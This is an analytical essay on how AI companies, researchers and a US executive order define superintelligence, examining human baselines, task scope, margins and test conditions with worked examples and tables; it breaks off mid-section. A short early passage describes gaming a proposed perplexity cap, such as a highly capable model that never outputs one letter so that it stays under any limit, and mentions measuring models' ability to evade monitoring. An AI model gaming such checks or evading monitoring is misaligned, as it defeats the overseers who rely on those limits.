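GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the capability index because OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the two by prediction loss reverses their order of capability. Three of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, have almost equal losses but index values of 130, 133 and 140.

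Mowshowitz finds the pattern in OpenAI's own chart, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart. This suggests that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came after pretraining. A scale that gives those two models similar scores is a poor guide to how either compares with a human expert.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of the effect using 19 downloadable reasoning models. The study predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress would have continued under a cap on perplexity. The share could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 75 percent, and closed models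 may behave differently, especially if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into later training. Kaplan warns of that shift and thinks it may be the more dangerous path.

Kaplan also objects that different companies' values are not comparable, because each company uses its own code as the test. The slopes of two companies' curves can be compared, but not their heights. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers Anthropic's perplexity. Suppose two models each give the next word a probability of 0.25. For the first model, the word is one token, so the loss per token is 1.39. The second model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, so its loss per token is 0.69, half as high, even though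 the two predictions are equally good.

This objection is the easiest to answer. Testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Ivanov made a similar correction. Larsen and colleagues think an independent group could fairly easily build a single test text for all companies.

Deliberate cheating would be harder to prevent. A model's perplexity is infinite if it gives zero probability to any token that occurs. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be the worst possible, so it would stay within any limit. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

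Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because they think slowing one source of progress is better than slowing none. They also find it plausible that later training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. That system would surpass the best human AI researcher without any improvement in perplexity.

Pachocki partly answers this by asking for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's reply suggests some. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That limit would still refer to humans, namely the people assigned to watch the AI with whatever tools they have. Their performance is much easier to test than that of the most intelligent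 person on the planet.

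## Better than the smartest humans assisted by AI

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy proposals released on 6 April 2026, defines superintelligence as AI systems that are "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". This human baseline moves as AI improves. Patheos' *OpenAI’s Proposed “Industrial Policy”* reprints the opening paragraph, which contains the definition.

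The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* takes "they" to mean the humans. This is surely right, because the condition would make no sense if "they" meant the AI systems, though the grammar allows it. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, leaves out the condition and describes AI that can outperform the smartest humans, which is a much easier test. AI had already passed that test in some areas. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* noted that AI systems could outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions, though they still had serious weaknesses. Human contestants in such competitions normally work without AI.

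The best reason to let the humans use AI in this comparison is that most of them will have it. OpenAI's paper proposes making access to AI as widespread as literacy or electricity, and having oversight bodies check government records with AI auditing tools. If that happens, an expert without AI will be an unrealistic standard. Beating such an expert would not show that an AI can beat the people who would compete with it or supervise it.

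### A person who adds five points

Suppose an expert working alone scores 60 out of 100 on a set of legal problems, an AI working alone scores 80, and the expert using that AI scores 85. The AI beats the unaided expert by 20 points, so it passes the unassisted test. It fails the assisted test because the expert using it catches some of its mistakes and scores 5 points higher.

The second result is more useful to a law firm, because the first shows that the firm should use the AI but not whether it should keep the expert.

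An AI can fail the assisted test and still replace the expert. If each point is worth $20,000 a year to the firm and the expert costs $150,000, the five extra points bring in only $100,000, so the firm saves money by using the AI alone. Many people could therefore lose their jobs to systems that are not superintelligent by OpenAI's definition. OpenAI's plan for unemployment doesn't depend on that definition, however. According to Patheos, extra support such as wage insurance would begin automatically once job losses from AI reached a preset level.

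### Which humans, and how much AI

OpenAI's wording doesn't specify which AI the humans may use, whether they work alone or together, or which tasks count. The paper describes progress by task length. According to The Decoder, it says leading systems have moved from tasks that take people minutes to tasks that take hours, and may soon handle projects that take months. But the length of a project doesn't determine whether a person could improve the AI's work on it.

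"The smartest humans" also may not be the ones who do best with AI. Suppose a brilliant mathematician scores 70 alone and only 82 with an AI, because she overrules it too often. A less gifted colleague scores 60 alone and 88 with the same AI. A new AI that scores 85 would outperform the smartest human assisted by AI, but not the assisted colleague. OpenAI's wording seems to refer to the mathematician, although an employer or a government would want the colleague.

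The amount of assistance also matters. A person might use a single chatbot or direct a million copies of the same model, a workforce the size of Amodei's "country of geniuses". Someone directing a million copies could lose to an AI only if their direction added nothing to what the copies could do by themselves.

A fair test could give both sides the same budget and require the human side to pay its experts from it. A legal expert who costs $1,000 a day would then have to contribute more than an extra $1,000 of computing would. This gets harder every year as computing costs fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate a fourfold fall each year, at which rate $1,000 would buy about 1,000 times as much AI work after five years. The expert could therefore stop being worth including even if their legal skill stayed the same.

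### If the humans may use the same AI

However capable an AI is, it can't outperform an expert who is allowed to use it and always submits its answers unchanged. If the AI scores 80 on a test, so does the expert.

Let a be the AI's score on its own, and c the score of people who use the same AI. People who know when to leave its answers alone can ensure that

c ≥ a,

whereas OpenAI's definition requires a > c. If the humans may use the same system, the AI can win only when they make its work worse. When they add nothing, the result is a tie.

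Even people who are good at their jobs can easily make some of an AI's work worse. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 test questions right, and an expert then reviews its answers. The expert corrects 10 of the 20 mistakes but also changes 5 right answers to wrong ones, so the final score is 85 instead of 90.

A better AI gets 98 right. If the expert corrects and spoils answers at the same rates as before, they fix one of the two mistakes and spoil about six right answers. The pair scores about 93, so the AI alone outperforms the expert assisted by AI. The expert is as skilled as before, but there are fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil.

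In general, let p be the share of questions the AI gets right, r the share of its mistakes that the expert corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the expert spoils. The expert helps when

r × (1 − p) > w × p,

which means that p must be below r/(r + w). With r at one half and w at one sixteenth, the expert stops helping once the AI gets more than about 89 percent right. A more cautious expert, who spoils only one right answer in 100, keeps helping until the AI gets about 98 percent right.

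This makes the definition depend on how well people judge their own limits. An AI that gets 95 percent right would be superintelligent compared with the first expert but not the second. If people were better trained in when to trust an AI, a system could stop counting as superintelligent without having changed.

### If they may use only older AI

Giving the humans an older AI avoids this problem, because they cannot copy the answers of the system they are competing against. But the result then depends on how old their AI is. In the following example, a new AI comes out every year and the human experts stay the same.

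| Year | New AI alone | Experts with the previous AI | Experts with the new AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| 2 | 90 | 85 | 92 |
| 3 | 96 | 92 | 96 |

Every new AI beats experts who use its predecessor, so by that version of the test superintelligence exists from the first year. No AI in the table beats experts who use the same system, but the experts' lead shrinks to a tie in year 3. Against experts limited to the tools they had before year 1, the AI's lead grows every year.

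For questions about control, the most sensible rule is to let people use the best AI other than the one under test and its copies. OpenAI's proposals include plans for containing dangerous systems that have already spread or can copy themselves. People carrying out such a plan could hardly trust advice from the system they were trying to contain, so they would use the next best one. Under this rule, however, a company's AI can stop being superintelligent when a rival releases a better assistant. In year 2, a rival model that brought the experts up to 91 would eliminate the new AI's 5-point lead.

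The choice of tools also affects Altman and Brockman's proposal to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that AI should maximise human empowerment, and gave this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. But if "people" includes people using the newest AI, each new model also raises the standard companies measure it against. People can always match a system by deferring to it, so a rule against exceeding them would never stop a company from building a stronger one. The limit needs to specify which tools people have, or measure something other than their joint score with the AI, such as whether they can still understand and correct what it does.

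### Freezing human technology at 2010

Genewein and colleagues address the same moving baseline in *From AGI to ASI*. They point out that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence on any task by building one and asking it to do the task. No AI could then count as superintelligent by surpassing people, and they reject this as contrary to the spirit of the term.

The illustration limits the experts to ten years of work and the technology of 2010 so that they cannot build a superintelligence first.

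If a definition specifies a fixed date for the humans' tools, forecasters in 2026 and 2036 can use the same baseline. Without a date, "humans assisted by AI" will describe much more capable people in 2036 than it does now.

The human side still has some AI under the freeze. Chess programs were already better than any person in 2010, so experts who wanted to play chess well would use one. They might also build new tools during their ten years. Real researchers who started with the technology of 2010 produced AlphaGo about six years later. A large, well-coordinated group trying to play Go as well as possible would probably build something similar, and a superintelligence would then have to beat that program instead of a human champion.

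A more awkward problem is that today's AI learns from what people have discovered since 2010. If the task were to find a cheap and precise way of editing genes, experts from 2010 would have to invent one, while the AI could describe CRISPR, which scientists introduced in 2012. The AI's success would partly reflect what humans had learned since 2010. Testers could avoid this by choosing problems that nobody has solved yet, or by training an AI only on text from before 2011, though that would be a different and probably weaker AI.

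The comparison also becomes less informative about living people over time. In 2040, an AI could easily outperform experts with 30-year-old tools while experts with up-to-date tools could still improve its work. That would not be a problem for Genewein and colleagues, who want a clear step above AGI, but it would matter to a government deciding whether its own staff could still check the system.

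### Human obsolescence

Genewein and colleagues also considered an alternative they call the "human obsolescence" definition. Under this definition, an AI is a superintelligence if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans.

In the worked case, the AI fails because the expert raises its score from 80 to 85. The year 3 AI in the table passes because it scores 96 with or without human help. The definition requires only a tie, so an AI can still qualify when people defer to it. This makes it a more workable version of OpenAI's wording when both sides have the same system.

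It is also a higher bar than the 2010 comparison. An AI could outperform a whole research field using old technology and still do better with human help. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the bar could be much higher if people can keep improving the work of AI systems far more capable than that.

They set the definition aside partly because it invites the mistaken conclusion that humans would be obsolete. Even if humans could no longer contribute any useful thinking to a powerful ASI, they would still be needed to use it to produce things that humans find useful and worthwhile. For example, an AI might design a better town centre than any group of planners, but the residents would still have to decide whether they wanted a park or a car park.

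Whether the residents' choice counts as help depends on how testers score the design. If the score measures how well the building work fits the instructions, the residents add nothing after giving those instructions. If it measures how much the residents like the result, asking them will nearly always raise the score, and the AI may never qualify.

Another weakness of comparing scores is that an average can hide large human contributions. Genewein and colleagues state the definition in terms of general intelligence and take inspiration from a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. That measure averages an agent's performance over every computable task, with simpler tasks counting for more. If people raise an AI's score by 20 points on one of 100 equally weighted tasks, the average rises by only 0.2 points, even if that task is as important as running a hospital.

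Someone would also have to decide how small a difference counts as performing "virtually identically", and detecting a small difference takes a large trial. Suppose researchers know the AI's own score exactly, and the scores of experts using it have a standard deviation of 15 points. They would need about 70 experts for an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point benefit at the usual 5 percent significance level. Detecting a one-point benefit would take about 1,760, and it would be hard to find that many people among the smartest humans in the world.

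## Wordings that leave the comparison open

OpenAI's definition, which compares an AI with AI-assisted people, would be hard to test, but it specifies which people the AI must surpass. Meta, Microsoft and the start-up Safe Superintelligence have each made superintelligence a company goal without making clear which people it must surpass.

### Three company missions

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a public letter of 30 July 2025, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight". He wants everyone to have a personal superintelligence that knows them deeply and helps with their goals, creative work and friendships. He says this sets Meta apart from others in the industry, whom he does not name, who want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work.

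Zuckerberg doesn't specify how capable the system must be. Someone who is bad at planning would get part of what his letter promises from a program that organised their week as well as a good secretary, even though the program surpassed no professional. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since used "superintelligence" for something much stronger. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Wang finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Zuckerberg, by contrast, promises everyone a superintelligence they can direct as they like.

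Safe Superintelligence describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, launched the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its website contains no definition of the product. The founders use the word "superintelligence" mainly to rule out other products, management overhead, and short-term commercial pressure. Fortune (2024) described artificial superintelligence as what people believe to be the ultimate breakthrough in AI, which doesn't identify a human baseline either.

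In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the CEO of Microsoft AI, starts from the common view that AGI matches human performance at all tasks, and describes superintelligence as going "far beyond that performance". He doesn't specify which humans' performance he means. He says his team will instead build "humanist superintelligence", which concentrates on particular domains such as medicine and is not meant to beat all humans at all tasks.

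Narrowing the scope makes the comparison easier to test. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes a difficult diagnostic case in every issue, and Suleyman reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system solved 85 percent of them, while human doctors reached about 20 percent at most. He doesn't specify which doctors, or whether they could consult colleagues and textbooks. He describes the coming "medical superintelligence" as having "expert level performance" across the full range of diagnostics. A system that only matched experts would still be better overall than any individual doctor, because no doctor is an expert in every specialty. Genewein and colleagues wouldn't count it as a superintelligence because, like AlphaFold, it would be superhuman in only one field.

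Microsoft's recruitment page, *MAI’s Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025), defines humanist superintelligence without comparing it to humans, as advanced AI that remains controllable, aligned and in service to humanity. "Advanced" is the only word about ability, so a controllable, aligned system of quite modest ability might qualify, while a far more capable system outside human control would not. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company puts human control ahead of maximum capability. The definition fits that priority, but it uses the word "superintelligence" for a kind of safety.

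### Does a company need a finish line?

A company pursuing superintelligence can choose this year's chips, staff and experiments without deciding exactly what would count as reaching it. A definition might even do harm, if engineers who know the test start improving the system's score instead of its ability. Suleyman would rather people discussed the technology's purpose than spent their time "endlessly debating capabilities or timing".

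A vague definition is defensible as a statement of direction, but the companies also say that superintelligence is near. Zuckerberg says it is "in sight", and Safe Superintelligence says it is "within reach". In *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post of June 2025, Altman wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". Nobody can check these claims without knowing which humans a superintelligence must surpass. Musk places surpassing any one person and surpassing everyone combined three to five years apart, so a company about to reach the first milestone could still be five years from the second.

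Safe Superintelligence has the greatest need for a definition, because a safe superintelligence is its only product. The company has nothing to deliver until it builds one, so its staff and investors need some way to recognise it. Meta and Microsoft can release better products every year, whether or not anyone calls them superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence also plans to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and nobody can tell whether safety is ahead without measuring both.

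### Two remarks by Altman

In the same post, Altman wrote that "in some big sense" ChatGPT was "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived". The baseline here is every person in history, taken one at a time. But the comparison is about power, which the next sentence explains by the hundreds of millions of people who rely on ChatGPT every day. At that scale, a small improvement can do a great deal of good, and a small flaw a great deal of harm.

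If an update saved each of 300 million users one minute a day, it would save 5 million hours daily, as much as 625,000 people work in an eight-hour day. No individual could save people that much time by hand. But a tool can affect hundreds of millions of people without being intelligent, as phone alarm clocks do every morning. Altman's post treats superintelligence as something still to come, so he wasn't claiming that ChatGPT was one. His remark gives OpenAI a good reason to be careful with updates, but it is very little evidence of how ChatGPT's abilities compare with a person's.

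In September 2025, Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that within a couple of years AI could plausibly make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own". He said that would "start to feel like" superintelligence (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*).

This is closer to a test, because people can date and examine a discovery. It is still hard to establish that humans "cannot" make a given discovery. The Navier–Stokes proof that Genewein and colleagues mention is a good candidate, but it would show only that mathematicians hadn't found a proof, and they might have found one with another ten years or a better-organised effort.

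"On their own" is also ambiguous. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which concerns the number of colours a map needs, by having a computer check well over a thousand cases. Nobody could realistically have checked them all by hand, so in one sense humans could not have made the discovery on their own. Yet the mathematicians supplied the ideas, and the computer was plainly not superintelligent. Altman presumably meant discoveries in which the AI supplies the ideas as well as the computation. To apply his test, someone would have to judge how much of each discovery came from the AI.

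### The US government renames AI

On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would now refer to AI as "super intelligence". He said the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake and it is not fake" (Walker 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). Trump had already polled his Truth Social followers about a new name, and "superior intelligence" won at least one of the polls. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the name Trump chose was already a technical term. Walker found it unclear whether Trump meant to refer to the existing concept.

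A week later, Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in everything except statutory documents. Giella quotes the order's definition, which covers whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Federal law defines that as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

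A spam filter meets this definition because it predicts which messages are junk and moves them out of the inbox. Software that recommends films also meets it. The definition is more exact than most in this field, but it mentions humans only as the people who set the objectives. The order gives spam filters the same name as frontier systems, which are the most advanced models. The White House's reasons for the change suit a narrower definition, because they refer to frontier systems that do much more than imitate or automate separate aspects of human intelligence.

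Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that Trump's order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition.

Official language changed faster. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has had a web page on AI since 2017. The agency updated it the day after the order, and its title is now *Super intelligence*. The page still lists NIST's AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. Giella found a similar mixture of terms at two departments. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, calls it the department's main effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. An Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" awards lists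 12 projects, half of which use the term "AI".

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" rather than "super intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that has reached, or is close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". That usage would keep the older meaning but leave the bar undefined. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate.

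Replacing "artificial" with "super" makes some important sentences ambiguous. Trump told the United Nations that "we will only encourage super intelligence", which could mean that the United States supports AI in general or that it supports building AI that surpasses humans. Many people who use a chatbot at work would agree with only the first. The next day, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered a plan by two members of Congress to ban superintelligence, meaning one type of AI. Under the executive order's usage, a ban on "super intelligence" would cover all AI, including spam filters.

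Giella notes that the industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two words and capital letters. This difference helps readers tell the terms apart, but it can't be heard in speeches, which the department's instructions cover along with emails and websites (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*).

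*A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, a November 2026 opinion article in Tom's Guide, cites a CNBC report that Zuckerberg and Musk both replaced "AI" with a "super" term on their latest earnings calls. If a company uses "superintelligence" for products it already sells, its statements about when superintelligence will arrive become very hard to interpret.

### Baselines that change in retelling

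Reporters can change a baseline that the speaker has named. Goldman did this in Fortune by leaving the AI assistance out of OpenAI's April 2026 definition. The technology news publisher Techstrong changed the same definition's "smartest humans" to "the collective brilliance of humanity", which replaces a few exceptional people with everyone. Nobody has the score for all of humanity that testing this version would require.

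In January 2026, Fortune described Altman's idea of superintelligence as smarter than all humans combined. None of his 2025 remarks discussed so far makes that comparison. In August he compared AI with OpenAI's research team, and in September he talked about discoveries. His closest remark, about data centres holding more than half of the world's intellectual capacity, came a month after Fortune's description.

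Altman's June post described recent systems as "smarter than people in many ways", but The Washington Times (2025) reported him as writing that AI makers had built systems "that are smarter than people". A system can be smarter than people in many ways and still do most jobs worse than they do. Without "in many ways", the sentence reads as though AI had already surpassed people in general.

Headlines are less precise because they have less room. Altman told *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models "that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Fortune's headline turned this into AI surpassing human intelligence by 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez then calls Altman "slightly less optimistic" than others such as Amodei, who expects AI to beat humans "in almost everything" by 2027. But the two men are predicting different events, since a model could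 do several things that no human can and still be worse than people at almost everything else. Amodei expects the harder milestone sooner, so they disagree by more than the three years between their forecasts.

### What thirteen wordings specify

A full comparison needs a human baseline, a task scope, a margin and conditions. In the table below, "Yes" means the wording gives a definite answer, even if it would be hard to test. "Partly" means the wording narrows the choice but leaves a major decision open. "All" or "nearly all" tasks count as a definite scope. A plain "better than" counts as a definite margin, because any lead satisfies it.

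| Wording | Human baseline | Task scope | Margin | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genewein and colleagues: better than the best possible group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland: twice the gap between the median and the best | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Amodei, 2024: smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Statement on Superintelligence: significantly better than all humans | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
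| Morris and colleagues, Level 5: better than 100 percent of humans | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Altman, September 2025: discoveries humans cannot make on their own | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| OpenAI, April 2026: better than the smartest humans assisted by AI | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Musk, January 2026: smarter than all of humanity collectively | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Suleyman, general definition: far beyond human performance at all tasks | No | Yes | Partly | No |
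| Son, 2024: 10,000 times smarter | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Meta: personal superintelligence | No | No | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence: a safe superintelligence | No | No | No | No |
| US executive order: any system that federal law calls AI | No | No | No | No |

Conditions are missing most often, from eight of the thirteen wordings. Six wordings have no task scope, four have no human baseline and three have no margin. Only the wording from Genewein and colleagues is marked "Yes" for conditions.

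The four wordings marked "Partly" for conditions each cover mainly one side of the comparison. Amodei, like Kokotajlo and Lifland, specifies how fast the AI runs and how many copies there are, but not what tools the humans have. Altman and OpenAI specify whether the humans have AI help, but not how much time or money the AI may use. An AI company can estimate its own system's speed and number of copies quite easily, and has less reason to think about what tools a Nobel Prize winner has.

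Most wordings settle the margin, though often by accident. Any lead counts as "smarter than", so Musk's wording has a definite margin even though he has never explained how to measure intelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence adds "significantly" and Suleyman adds "far beyond". Both phrases require a bigger lead, but two testers could disagree about whether an AI's lead is big enough. Son gives a number, which would settle the question if there were a scale to go with it. Kokotajlo and Lifland's margin has an agreed multiple but still requires a choice between differences and ratios.

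Missing conditions matter most when a result is near the threshold or depends heavily on the setup. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, varied greatly with the testing software. If the best human's score fell between the model's two results, the model would surpass that person with only one of the setups, and the eight wordings without conditions would not determine which result counts.

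## Where the definitions conflict

Two fully specified definitions can still disagree about the same AI. Sometimes one is stricter, so any AI that meets it also meets the other. In other cases, an AI could meet either one and fail the other, so neither is stricter.

### Which baselines imply which

The table shows what follows if an AI beats a baseline on every task in a fixed list.

| An AI that beats | Must also beat | May still lose to |
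| --- | --- | --- |
| The best individual at each task | Every individual's average | A group |
| The best individual or group at each task | The best individual at each task | People with better tools or more time |
| Humanity's summed output | Any one person's or team's total output | The best individual, or a team, at a difficult task |
| A large group with 2010 technology | The best individual with 2010 technology | Experts who use today's AI |
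| Experts who use today's AI | The same experts without AI, if AI improves their work | A large group with ten years to work |

The second row is the standard set by Genewein and colleagues, who count the best individual or the best-sized group, whichever does better on the task. Let b(t) be the better of those two scores. Then an AI that meets the standard satisfies

a(t) > b(t) ≥ max over h of h(t),

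so it is also ahead of the best individual. The argument still works if the definition allows a few failures. An AI that beats b(t) on 990 tasks out of 1,000 beats the best individual on at least those 990.

Outperforming a group implies outperforming any individual only if both comparisons allow the same time and tools. An AI may write a better legal brief than any person or group could write in a day, but a lawyer who has a month may still write a better one. In the illustration by Genewein and colleagues, the humans get ten years and the AI at most one, so only the difference in tools is a problem. Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical proofs, dates from 2013. A group limited to 2010 technology would start without it, so an AI could outperform the whole group and still lose to one mathematician who uses Lean.

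An AI that beats the best individual at each task may not beat a group. In the pension-fund example, an AI scored higher than either specialist but was too slow to do both their jobs in a month.

An AI can exceed humanity's total output without surpassing the best individual or the best group. A free translation website can translate more words in a day than all the world's professional translators, but the best translator, or a translator working with a poet, may still translate a poem better. Surpassing the best group does require exceeding humanity's total output when a task is large enough to occupy everyone. The best group for translating every book in the world's libraries would include every translator alive, so the AI would have to outperform all of them combined.

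An AI could meet either of the last two definitions in the table without meeting the other. Suppose that on some problem a large group with 2010 technology scores 70, a new AI scores 80, and three experts using a rival company's AI score 84. The new AI beats the group but not the experts. On a problem where years of patient work help, the group might score 90 and the three experts, who have only a month, 75. An AI that scores 80 now beats the experts but not the group. If either pattern held across all tasks, the AI would be superintelligent by only one of the definitions.

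### What a whole field could not do

Late in 2026, AI began to surpass what entire research fields had achieved on some problems, while people were still ahead on others.

The clearest success is in topology. Two spaces match continuously if one can be stretched into the other without tearing or gluing. They match smoothly only if the stretching also leaves no creases. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding a space that matches the sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), OpenAI's six papers also argue that there are infinitely many such spaces. The Lean checker accepted the central theorem, which concerns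 only one of them but is enough to disprove the conjecture.

Kim Morrison, a former research mathematician who writes about Lean, calls the smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture the last great problem of geometric topology. Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that OpenAI gave two proofs. One uses mathematical objects called monopoles, and only this one has been checked in Lean. The other uses "lasagna modules", which Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich in a 2022 paper.

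On this problem, the AI did better than every topologist had done, separately or together. It is less clear whether it beat a human collective in Genewein and colleagues' sense, for two reasons. Only specialists in four-dimensional topology could work seriously on the conjecture, and there are far fewer of them than the tens of thousands of experts in the illustration. The AI also had the specialists' papers, while a group restricted to what people knew in 2010 would have had to invent lasagna modules first.

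The result is also only weak evidence that AI can beat experts who use AI. Morrison has started a project to write the second proof in Lean and invites readers to have their AIs work on it. Morrison adds that it would be "even better" if mathematicians who know the subject corrected the plan. This is one person's opinion, given within a day of the papers, but it suggests that specialists can still improve on what the AIs would do alone.

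OpenAI's other famous result of the autumn is easier to compare with the human side of the DeepMind illustration, because the amount of AI used is public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that an unreleased model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, using 10,000 agents. If all the agents worked throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, or 440 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. The experts in the illustration put in 300,000 person-years. Even if each agent thought ten times as fast as a mathematician, the total for this problem would be only 4,400 person-years, a small fraction of the humans' time in the definition.

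### What people can still do better

Forecasting is the clearest example. In May 2026, Metaculus's professional forecasters were still well ahead of the AI systems the site scores, though models have improved since and the lead may not have lasted. Experts may also be ahead at planning a large proof in an unfamiliar area, if Morrison is right about the lasagna modules, but nobody has scored that task.

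The remaining human leads are probably concentrated in work that is hard to score. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that current training methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. A computer can check whether a proof is correct, for example, but it may be unclear for years whether a manager made a good decision. If this pattern holds, the per-task standard will be hardest to check on the tasks where people stay ahead longest.

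### Neither an easier bar nor a harder one

The task scope in a definition matters as much as the human baseline. The events of 2026 therefore don't fit an order based on baseline size alone, in which AI first beats the best individual, then the best organisation and finally everyone.

| | On at least one task | On every cognitive task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better than the best individual | Reached long ago, in chess | Not reached |
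| Better than a whole field has done | Reached in topology, December 2026 | Not reached |

The standards get harder down each column and from left to right. But an AI can meet the bottom-left standard without meeting the top-right one, as the topology result shows. The reverse is also possible. An AI slightly better than the best individual at everything, but running as a single slow copy, might never do anything that a large research field could not.

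The evidence is harder to interpret because it comes from different systems. An internal OpenAI model disproved the Poincaré conjecture, but the systems that lost to Metaculus's professional forecasters were different ones, and the internal model might do better. AlphaFold is a clearer example because it is a single system. It has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as scientists had worked out by experiment, but it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. Its predictions are usually less accurate than a good experiment, so it surpasses the field mainly in output.

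Genewein and colleagues expect this unevenness to continue. Current models are already superhuman in many respects, so they expect the first AGI, which need only match the median person on most tasks, to be superhuman on many of them. By their definitions, a system could outperform a research field in mathematics and still not qualify as AGI, let alone ASI, if it were worse than the median person at too many other tasks.

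For safety, the bottom left of the table may matter more than the top right. According to Pachocki, AI does not have to exceed all human abilities to be very useful or very dangerous, and "just needs to surpass enough of them". A system that could break into any computer network would threaten governments even if it forecast events less accurately than professional forecasters. A law that applied only to AI that beats the best person at every task would take effect too late to stop such a system. But a law triggered by any single superhuman ability would be too broad, because it would have covered chess programs.

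### Is AI already smarter than any human?

At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be by 2027 at the latest. Whether he was right about 2026 depends on how one reads "smarter than any human".

Musk cannot have meant a system that is better than every person at some task, because he was describing something still to come, and chess programs met that standard decades ago.

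If the claim means that an AI has a higher average than any individual, it is probably true. No individual can do research-level mathematics, write software in dozens of programming languages and also answer detailed questions about medicine and law. The result depends on how much each task counts, but only an odd weighting would reverse it. For example, if an AI scores 60 on forecasting and 90 on everything else, and a professional forecaster scores 90 and 60, the forecaster has the higher average only if forecasting makes up more than half of the total.

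If the claim means better than the best person at every task, it was false in May 2026, when the professional forecasters were ahead of AI. It was probably still false in December, because people are likely to keep their lead longest in work that is hard to score. This reading is closest to Musk's own words of September 2025, "smarter than any single human at anything".

Musk's forecast from August 2026 is easier to meet because it covers only digital work and gives AI until the end of 2027. But forecasting is digital work, so the AI would still have to beat professional forecasters.

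A supporter of Musk and a critic will both be right about the AI of 2026 if the supporter compares it with the average human and the critic uses the forecasters' definition. Musk could resolve the disagreement by saying which standard he meant.

### OpenAI's wordings in order

Musk has used roughly the same two phrases since 2024. OpenAI and its leaders have changed theirs much more:

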